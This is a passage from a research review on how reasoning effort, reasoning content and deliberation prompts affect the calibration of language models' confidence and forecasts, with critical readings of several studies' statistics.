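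The last row comes from a separate run in which models were given only the names of the levels, without percentages. This row is the best controlled comparison because Qwen3 is a single model that can run with or without thinking, while the other pairs also differ in training.

The paper's main result is that reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is slightly uncertain because in one of the 33, on mathematics questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen has a worse ECE (0.105 compared with 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error. The pattern in the table above doesn't depend on those rows.

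The effect depends somewhat on how models express confidence. When they wrote a plain number between 0 and 1, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons on the two factual sets, but the lower ECE in only five. GLM's ECE on NonambigQA, for example, rose from 0.217 to 0.306. Discrimination thus improved more consistently than ECE, and recalibration can lower ECE but can't improve discrimination. For some pairs, however, the gain in discrimination was small. Across five resamples of TriviaQA, AUROC averaged 0.774 for Qwen2.5 and 0.789 for R1-Distill-Qwen, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each.

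*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons on a wider range of questions. The table shows the results on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained to imitate long reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Skywork is R1-Distill-Qwen after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

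| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
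| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

On AIME, much of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy, but AUROC also rose a lot. On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changed for any model, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate reasoning had a worse ECE than the ordinary one.

The difference on factual questions is partly due to which ones each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined only 76. Zeng and colleagues left declined questions out of ECE, so a model gets no credit for saying it doesn't know. On the questions that only R1-Distill-Qwen attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time with an average confidence of about 75%. On questions both models answered, the ECE gap was smaller, with 0.591 for Qwen2.5 and 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen.

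### Which parts of the reasoning matter

If reasoning improves calibration, a model's confidence should become more accurate as it reasons. Yoon and colleagues cut off each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and had the model state an answer and a confidence each time. On both factual sets, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA they were best calibrated before writing any reasoning.

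In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in its reasoning. Its confidence rose after the reasoning added a supporting detail, fell after it mentioned Pericles as an alternative, and rose again after it ruled him out.

To find out which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning matter, the researchers edited the reasoning and gave it back to the model. One edit removed a passage in which the model assessed its confidence. Another removed or reworded hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". A third kept only the parts that supported the final answer, cutting alternatives and changes of direction.

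| Reasoning | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only support for the answer | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was almost the same in the first four rows and three to four points lower in the last. With only supporting reasoning, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. This result is the closest parallel in language models to the 1980 finding by Koriat and colleagues that supporting reasons do not improve calibration.

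One-sided reasoning did, however, keep about half of the AUROC gain from reasoning on TriviaQA and most of it on NonambigQA. The alternatives therefore seem to have done more to reduce overconfidence than to separate right answers from wrong ones. The loss in AUROC may be even smaller, because GPT-4.1, which did the editing for the third and fourth rows, received only the text before the assessment of confidence, so the second row may be the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, cutting the alternatives lowered AUROC from 0.763 to 0.734 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.718 to 0.728 on NonambigQA.

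The edit also removed more than alternatives. The paper gives one before-and-after example, for the question of which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original reasoning goes through Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before reaching Denmark, and ends with "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". The one-sided version is a few sentences long and contains no expression of doubt. Removing hedges alone raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.109, so the loss of hedges may account for much of the increase to 0.161. A control that deleted the same amount of other text would show how much the length matters.

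Removing the hedges improved AUROC but worsened ECE. Without them, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65% on TriviaQA, and its answers at 95% were generally right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two levels. But AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so merging levels raises it only if the finer distinctions had ranked answers worse than chance. Another possible explanation is that the model hedges about both right and wrong answers. Hedging would then lower its confidence to a more realistic level but make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by confidence, as a blanket request for doubt might.

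Yoon and colleagues also tried to prompt three ordinary models to reason this way by showing them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on other trivia questions. ECE and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual sets. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two points.

These improvements look larger than they should because the baseline used a two-message version of the confidence prompt, which generally worked worse than the single-message version. GLM-4's single-message scores on TriviaQA were 0.084 and 0.675, so the examples still helped a lot. For Qwen2.5 on NonambigQA, the single-message AUROC was 0.720, better than the 0.696 with examples. Even so, this is among the better evidence that a prompt can improve discrimination by changing how an ordinary model reasons.

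### Making the reasoning longer

The same paper suggests that the benefit doesn't simply grow with length. When a reasoning model was about to stop, Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," and let it continue, sometimes for several rounds, but calibration didn't reliably improve.

Companies also sell models whose reasoning the user can adjust, either by setting a thinking budget (a limit on reasoning tokens) or by picking an effort level such as low, medium or high. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three levels with o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. From low to high effort on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose more than accuracy did.

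Their abstract nevertheless says that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The main support is an analysis of questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

That is harmful, but it doesn't show that discrimination got worse. If confidence also rose by 15 points on the questions o3-mini always got right, the gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers would be wider than before. Mei and colleagues don't report the change for right answers or give AUROC. High confidence in wrong answers also occurs in models released after early 2025. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), wrong answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average confidence above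 91%.

Lacombe and colleagues varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's budget over a much wider range, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and had the model guess the confidence level (low, medium, high or very high) that the panel's experts had given each one.

| Thinking budget | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 41.7% |
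| 64–192 tokens (best) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The model's labels were on average 6% too confident without thinking and 21.3% too confident with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second dataset of expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

In this experiment, the model rated how sure experts were about a statement, whereas the other studies measured how sure a model was of its own answers. A model that chose "high" too often misjudged the experts, but its confidence in its own answers might still match its accuracy. For example, it could be 40% confident each time it chose "high" and be right 40% of the time. The accuracy figures are also noisy. Each is based on 300 statements, which gives a margin of error of more than five percentage points, and the lowest accuracy among many reasoning budgets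 will be low partly by chance.

Search raised accuracy far more than thinking did, to 88.3% for the same model. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information limits these models more than reasoning does. That may be right, but the statements come from public reports that print the label beside each one, so search may sometimes have returned the answer itself.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, claim that calibration can get worse as reasoning grows. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four prompts, from "Answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work. Only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable, and they tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. Their figures also contradict each other. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because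 averaging the size of each bin's gap can't give less than letting the gaps cancel:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar c_b-\bar y_b\right|\;\ge\;\left|\bar c-\bar y\right|$$

Yet for Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning, the paper reports an ECE of 0.044 and overconfidence of 0.493. If the overconfidence figures are right, the longest reasoning halved overconfidence to 0.245, which would be an improvement, contrary to what the title suggests. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

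*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly at three effort levels. The models answered 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious, by giving an estimate with a 95% interval. The share of a model's intervals that contain the true value is called coverage, and it should be about 95% if the model is well calibrated.

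Coverage was between 9% and 44% for every combination of model and effort. Pooled across models, it didn't change significantly with effort, although the intervals widened. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Results at low effort aren't always comparable, because with a budget of 2,000 tokens DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its tokens before answering and gave no valid estimate for 89% of the questions.

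The prompts' wording may explain some of the low coverage. At least one prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey usually reflects only sampling error. A model that interpreted the phrase that way would give a narrow interval even if its estimate was uncertain for other reasons.

A correction fitted to past results worked much better than more effort. For questions with known answers, Hobor and colleagues divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval. They then found the value $\hat q$ that about 95% of these ratios stayed below, and replaced each new interval with one extending $\hat q$ times the original width on either side of the estimate. If $\hat q$ is 2, an estimate of 25% with an interval from 20% to 30% gets a new interval from 5% to 45%. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. Like recalibration, this correction can't identify which estimates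 are poor.

### Effort in the newest models

Tests on models released in the second half of 2026 are still rare. The most informative is *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgment in AI agents that run experiments. One part varies reasoning effort over 66 tasks and scores the intervals the agents report. At default effort, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote similar amounts, with medians of about 3,300 and 3,500 tokens per task, but GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true value 94% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's 62%.

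More reasoning effort helped the Claude 5.5 models a great deal. Their intervals also improved on control tasks, so the models weren't just widening every interval. But Claude Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra's default result only at its two highest settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 never matched that result. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low. The amount of reasoning is therefore a poor guide to which models are better calibrated, even if more reasoning helps a particular model.

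These gains may have come more from better science than from better self-assessment, since an agent that notices a flaw in an experiment can correct its estimate. Effort had a weaker effect in other studies. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), where models give intervals around their forecasts, more effort generally improved the intervals but made little difference for GPT-5.1.

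### Phrases such as "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before reconsidering something. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, examined how such phrases relate to confidence in six reasoning models and three ordinary ones. They collected the models' reasoning on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, appended "So, the answer is" to it, and measured the token probability of the chosen option. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each phrase was associated with higher or lower probability.

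In a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "wait" and "hmm" were unexpectedly associated with higher confidence, while "perhaps" was associated with lower confidence. In a Qwen model trained the same way, "really stuck" was also associated with lower confidence. The same phrase often had opposite effects in different models, so the researchers could not identify any phrase that raises or lowers confidence in every model.

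A phrase may be associated with high confidence without causing it. To test for causation, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, and in another run to use them. Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, which they interpret as evidence of a causal effect. But telling the models to use the phrases also lowered ECE in five of the nine. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them should have raised ECE.

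| Model | Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Ordinary reasoning | 75.9% | 0.198 | 0.450 | 0.604 |
| Qwen3 | Phrases avoided | 82.6% | 0.166 | 0.344 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 | Phrases used | 81.5% | 0.167 | 0.359 | 0.566 |
| R1 Llama | Ordinary reasoning | 62.0% | 0.245 | 0.615 | 0.691 |
| R1 Llama | Phrases avoided | 25.1% | 0.079 | 0.769 | 0.528 |
| R1 Llama | Phrases used | 48.8% | 0.267 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

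The two opposite instructions had nearly the same effect on Qwen3, and both raised its accuracy. Any extra instruction about style might have done the same. For R1 Llama, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, avoiding the phrases reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. Its ECE was the lowest of any model in the study only because its confidence collapsed as well.

### Why the results seem to conflict

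The effect of reasoning on calibration depends a good deal on whether the model knows enough to answer. Yoon's and Zeng's groups both compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The reasoning model had a lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.042 versus 0.129), where it got 73% of answers right, but a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.702 versus 0.623), where it got 7% right. A model can use reasoning to weigh the facts it has learned against each other, but not to supply missing ones, and a plausible argument for a guess may make the guess seem more likely to be right. The prompts also differed, which may account for some of the difference in results. Reasoning may also improve calibration on SimpleQA in larger models, as DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower ECE there than DeepSeek-V3.

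Missing knowledge can't be the only problem, because confidence sometimes becomes less accurate even on questions that contain everything needed to solve them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after solving questions. Confidence was often more accurate afterward, but on logic questions Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

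*CALIBER* points out that ratings before and after solving measure different things, so a change in confidence isn't necessarily an error. The fall in AUROC looks more like one, because after solving, the model has its reasoning and answer as well as the question, and should be able to rank its answers at least as well as before.

The difference between stated confidence and token probability explains only part of the conflict between studies. Written reasoning inflates the probability of the answer token, which helps explain why reasoning looks so harmful in studies that measure that probability, such as those by Ozaki's group and by Fu and colleagues. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability in four of seven tests on reasoning models, whereas token probability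 had done better in ordinary models. But Mei and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both measured stated confidence, so their disagreement must have other causes.

One such cause may be that additional reasoning often repeats the first answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer an average of about eight times per question, and in about 87% of replies every proposal was the same. If the extra length is mostly such repetition, appending "Wait," would add text without adding a serious alternative. This fits the editing experiment, where reasoning that only supported the answer left the model as overconfident as it was with no reasoning. The explanation remains a conjecture because none of these studies compared reasoning that explored alternatives with equally long reasoning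 that rechecked one answer.

The same paper shows that comparing long and short replies is misleading because confidence itself affects length. The researchers found a pattern in the models' activations that tracks stated confidence. Changing its strength while a model was reasoning made replies about 1,300 tokens shorter or 2,500 tokens longer, depending on the direction of the change, with little effect on accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found lower accuracy and lower confidence after longer reasoning, but the length may not have caused either, since models probably think longer about questions they find hard.

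Training matters as well. *TRAPSBench* (2026) gives models questions that can't be answered from the accompanying video. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 4 to 13 percentage points more of these questions as unanswerable. In another pair of models, the thinking version was worse at declining to answer. Reducing the thinking budget of Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its calibration.

### What a prompt can still change

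Ordinary deliberation prompts seem to do little for models that already reason before answering. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts on four reasoning models. One asked only for an answer and confidence, and the others asked the model to think step by step, rate each step, or give five guesses. Accuracy and calibration were about the same with all four prompts. In earlier studies, however, asking for several guesses had lowered ECE for several of the ordinary chat models.

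Asking a model to think about its confidence also adds little. Yoon and colleagues told every model to assess its confidence thoroughly, but three of the six reasoning models rarely did so until the researchers inserted a sentence that began the assessment. Removing the assessment from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 and changed ECE only slightly, raising it on one of the two factual datasets and lowering it on the other.

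A separate review can have a larger effect, but it can also worsen calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model, which rated the answer but could not change it. A neutral request to consider the uncertainty slightly raised average ECE. A request to find flaws lowered ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, where they had been very overconfident. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the models, review increased overconfidence, and the share of answers it rated at 90–95% nearly doubled. Without AUROC, we can't tell whether the two models that improved had identified their errors or had only become less confident.

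Zeng and colleagues had models rate their confidence in a second message after answering. This raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on five of six question sets, for example from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA. Skywork's ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.076 on AIME but rose on both sets of science questions.

The user can also change the effort level and whether the prompt allows the model to decline to answer. Neither has a reliable effect on every model, but both can change which questions a model answers and how often it is right. A recalibration formula fitted at one effort level may therefore be wrong at another. For example, more effort on GPQA raised accuracy by more than it reduced ECE, so a correction based on low-effort answers could make a model underconfident at higher effort.

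## Tests on forecasting questions

A trivia or exam question may have appeared in a model's training data along with its answer. A forecasting question avoids this problem if the event happens after the training data ends. If the event has already happened by the time of the test, a model that can search the web might still find the outcome, so researchers have to control what the model sees. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave models only news from before a cutoff date and scored each forecast against the outcome reported in later news.

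In most of the earlier tests, a model chose an answer and stated its confidence that the answer was right. In forecasting tests, it usually gets a yes-or-no question about an event and states the probability of yes. The boldness of a forecast is also measured differently, as its distance from 50%, so a forecast of 10% is as bold as one of 90%. Calibration and AUROC are scored against whether the events take place.

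Some of the uncertainty in forecasting questions lies in the events themselves, and no prompt can remove it, so even an excellent forecaster's Brier score stays above zero. A useful baseline is 0.25, the score of a forecaster who always states 50%.

### Thirty-eight prompts on one hundred questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of deliberation prompts in forecasting. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on forecasting platforms, prediction markets and economic data. The questions ranged from whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of 2024 to whether a French weather station would record a warmer day a week later. All resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data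 ended, and the prompts included no news.

The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed an instruction. From each forecast's Brier score, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's score for the same model and question, so a negative difference is an improvement. They then estimated each prompt's average effect with a preregistered statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between models.

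| Prompt | Key wording | Brier change | z | Mean distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | −2.56 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" | −0.011 | −2.07 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | "Approach this question step-by-step" | −0.011 | −2.04 | 17.2 |
| Pros and cons | "generate a list of pros and cons" | −0.009 | −1.62 | 15.2 |
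| Premortem | "What chain of events and factors prevented this outcome?" | −0.008 | −1.47 | 15.4 |
| Sources of uncertainty | "What key information is missing or unclear?" | −0.005 | −0.93 | 14.2 |
| Self-critique | "review your response to identify any potential errors or omissions" | −0.004 | −0.64 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | "Simulate a 3 turn debate between two sides" | −0.003 | −0.58 | 13.9 |
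| Warning | "Be cautious of overconfidence" | 0.000 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Bayesian reasoning | "Start with a prior probability" | +0.030 | 5.44 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | "Generate 5 candidate answers" | +0.033 | 6.12 | 17.5 |
| Control | | | | 13.4 |

The z column gives each change divided by its standard error. A value beyond ±1.96 would be significant if the researchers had tested only one prompt, but 37 prompts should produce about two such results by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the two harmful prompts differed significantly from the control.

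The p-values in the paper make the other results look weaker than they are. For the frequency prompt, the paper lists a p-value of 0.128 and an "adjusted" one of 0.774. But a z of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0104, the third smallest of the 37, and the correction multiplies it by 37/3, which gives 0.128. So the first column seems to hold p-values that were already corrected, and the second column seems to hold the same values corrected again. The frequency prompt's result is still not significant, but it is much closer to significance than 0.774 suggests.

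The study could easily have missed a small benefit. With a standard error of about 0.0055, a prompt had to improve the Brier score by about 0.016 to be significant after the correction. That is a large improvement, because the models' average scores of 0.208 to 0.227 were only 0.02 to 0.04 better than always stating 50%. The Bayesian prompt worsened the score by 0.030, which is most of the models' advantage over that baseline.

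A simpler preregistered analysis found significant improvements for the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt and a "step-back" prompt that asks for a general principle to guide the reasoning. This analysis treated all of a prompt's forecasts, up to 391, as independent even though four models forecast the same 100 events, so the result is suggestive at best.

The prompts to list pros and cons and to imagine a premortem are the closest to the human technique of considering the opposite, and neither clearly helped. The premortem prompt was also a poor fit for these questions because the model had to imagine that it was "one year from now", although the events were due within weeks.

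The bare warning about overconfidence didn't make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that some successful techniques work on people by hinting at how to respond, but the warning didn't have that effect on the models. Their forecasts were already close to 50%, so they may have had little room to become more cautious.

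### Why two prompts did harm

The two harmful prompts both made forecasts bolder, which could explain the damage. But step-by-step reasoning was almost as bold as the prompt that proposes five answers, and it did no harm. The Brier score can be split in a way that separates boldness from accuracy. Let $d$ be a forecast's distance from 50%, written as a proportion, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and $-1$ if it was on the wrong side. Then

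$$\text{Brier}=0.25+\underbrace{\overline{d^2}}_{\text{cost of boldness}}-\underbrace{\overline{s\,d}}_{\text{reward for direction}}$$

where the bars denote averages. A bolder forecast always costs more, and it earns the cost back only if it tends to lean the right way. Schoenegger and colleagues did not make this calculation, but the mean and standard deviation that they report for each prompt's forecasts are enough for a rough version. The table shows changes from the control. It uses simple averages of the Brier changes, which are about 0.005 more favorable to every prompt than the estimates above.

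| Prompt | Brier change | Cost of boldness | Reward for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.019 | +0.010 | +0.029 |
| Base rate first | −0.016 | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| Step by step | −0.016 | +0.017 | +0.033 |
| Pros and cons | −0.014 | +0.003 | +0.017 |
| Premortem | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.016 |
| Self-critique | −0.009 | +0.018 | +0.027 |
| Simulated debate | −0.008 | −0.005 | +0.003 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | +0.027 | +0.002 |
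| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.028 | +0.015 | −0.013 |

The Bayesian prompt did harm almost entirely because it made forecasts bolder, moving them much further from 50% without making them lean toward the correct outcome any more than before. Boldness accounts for about half of the harm from the prompt that proposes five answers. The rest came from forecasts that leaned toward the wrong outcome more often or more strongly. Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder, but they were accurate enough to offset the harm.

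The Bayesian prompt included instructions to start with a prior probability and update it "for each new piece of information". Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. This could lead to double counting. Suppose the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model lists three considerations that each double the odds. The odds become 8 to 4, or a probability of 67%. If all three restate the same fact, only one doubling is justified, and the forecast should be 33%.

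Later evidence makes this explanation more plausible. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of biology experiments one at a time and recorded the forecast after each. Every model they tested changed its forecast more than the evidence justified. Qwen3-30B without reasoning was the worst, with changes about eight times too large. A prompt that requires an explicit update for every piece of information gives a model more opportunities to make that mistake.

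The other harmful prompt asked for five candidate answers, an evaluation of each, and then a choice of "the most promising answer". This suits a question with many possible answers better than a request for a probability. If the five candidates are 20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 70%, their average is 41%, but the model must still discard four of them. For factual questions, Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses with a probability for each, which lets the model express its uncertainty. A similar prompt in the forecasting study, which asked for three answers and then the most consistent one, also raised the Brier score by 0.009, but the increase was not statistically significant.

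### What the Brier score can hide

The reward for direction differs from AUROC because, if most events don't happen, a model can lean the right way more often just by lowering all its forecasts. The results show signs of this. The control's average forecast was 45.3%. The six prompts with the lowest averages (42.7% to 43.7%) all improved the Brier score, and the five with the highest (47.0% to 47.9%) all worsened it. The base-rate and frequency prompts were among the six that improved it, and both harmful prompts were among the five that worsened it.

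The frequency prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.7%. The Brier score includes the squared gap between the average forecast and the share of events that took place. How much of the improvement the lower average explains therefore depends on that share, which the paper doesn't report for its 100 events. If 30% took place, the squared gap fell from 0.023 to 0.016, which accounts for about half of the estimated improvement of 0.014. If 40% took place, it fell by only 0.002. A recalibration formula that subtracts a little from every forecast would reduce the squared gap in the same way.

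The premortem prompt is an exception to the pattern, since it improved the score even though its average forecast was high, at 46.9%. But a better Brier score doesn't by itself show that a prompt helped the model distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. Schoenegger and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC, so we can't tell from their study whether any prompt improved or harmed calibration itself.

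The measures can also rank models differently. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 news questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score had almost the same Brier score (0.1648 and 0.1653). But the copy trained on the Brier score had the better AUROC (0.751 compared with 0.741), while the copy trained on the logarithmic score had the better ECE (0.043 compared with 0.057).

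Tests that do report ECE for forecasting prompts have mixed results. Across four comparisons in *CHAIN* (2026), step-by-step prompting lowered average ECE from 0.177 to 0.156. It also lowered the average Brier score from 0.265 to 0.259, but that is still worse than the score from always stating 50%. ECE improved in three of the comparisons, in one case from 0.198 to 0.113. In the fourth, it rose from 0.123 to 0.164, and accuracy fell from 67% to 60%.

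### Combined prompts and early reasoning models

Developers usually combine several instructions in one prompt, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. Some prompts combined instructions that had looked promising in the first study. Others came from earlier forecasting research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. The researchers used the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, to the original four.

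| Prompt | Brier change | z |
|---|---|---|
| All promising instructions from research on people | −0.009 | −1.65 |
| Frequency and step by step | −0.008 | −1.44 |
| All promising instructions | −0.006 | −1.10 |
| Base rate and frequency | −0.004 | −0.80 |
| Base rate and step by step | 0.000 | 0.07 |
| Reasons for no, reasons for yes, then weigh them | +0.003 | 0.60 |
| The same with ratings and a check for over- or underconfidence | +0.004 | 0.65 |
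| Conditional odds | +0.023 | 4.17 |

No combination of instructions significantly improved the score, even though the researchers had picked the instructions for doing well on these same questions. That selection should have favored the combinations, so the result casts doubt on the gains in the first study. The base-rate and step-by-step instructions each improved the score by 0.011 alone but had no effect together. Combining the base-rate and frequency instructions lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the score by only 0.004, so lower forecasts were not always better.

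The one significant result was harmful, and it came from a prompt by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The prompt asks for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements, then for the odds of the event if each statement is true, and finally for overall odds. It never asks how likely the related statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false. A forecaster needs both, because

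$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

If an event has a 60% chance when $B$ is true and a 10% chance when $B$ is false, and $B$ has a 20% chance of being true, the right forecast is 20%. A model that has written down 60% might easily stay too close to it. This would resemble the experiments Koehler reviewed, in which people who temporarily assumed a claim came to find it more likely. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, well above each model's average across all the prompts, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

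Schoenegger and colleagues describe the results with reasoning models as largely identical. Averaged across all prompts, o1's Brier score was 0.216, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.208. They don't report each prompt's effect on the reasoning models separately, so a prompt could have helped one model and harmed another.

Many of the questions also gave models little to reason about, because without current data a model can hardly do better than guess whether an interest rate will rise or a day will be warmer within a week. Prompts might help more on questions with news attached. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) had models list and rate reasons for no and then for yes. Adding news improved some forecasts but worsened others, for instance when a model anchored on rumors or gave recent events too much weight.

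Instructions for current forecasting agents still combine most of these techniques. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells its agents to list reasons for and against each outcome, to ask "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?", and to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. The last instruction addresses the overreaction Igoe and colleagues measured. None of the Bayesian, frequency and base-rate prompts in the 38-prompt study contained that instruction.

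### Recalling a base rate and being told one

The base-rate prompts above require the model to recall the base rate from memory, but Igoe and colleagues provided it. Each of their questions states a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug increases the activity of a particular gene in a cancer cell line. The model is given the results of related experiments and estimates the probability that the decisive experiment supported the hypothesis. Because the data are public, some of the answers may have been in a model's training data, which can't happen with questions about future events.

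GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Their probabilities were too low because the researchers had balanced the set so that half the hypotheses were true. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, though a model that gives a true hypothesis a 10% chance is also too confident that it is false.

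Telling models to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination, possibly because models pull their forecasts toward 50% unevenly, losing distinctions they would otherwise have made. Platt scaling improved calibration more without worsening discrimination, but unlike the prompt, which needs only the base rate, it needs graded answers.

The models' low probabilities had some basis. In two of the three data sources, only about 9% to 10% of measurements were positive before the researchers balanced the data, so a model that recalled a realistic base rate would have done badly on this test. In practice, a user who knows how often the answer is yes among the questions at hand has information the model can't get by deliberating. If the user doesn't know, the model has to choose which past cases are similar, and it may choose badly.

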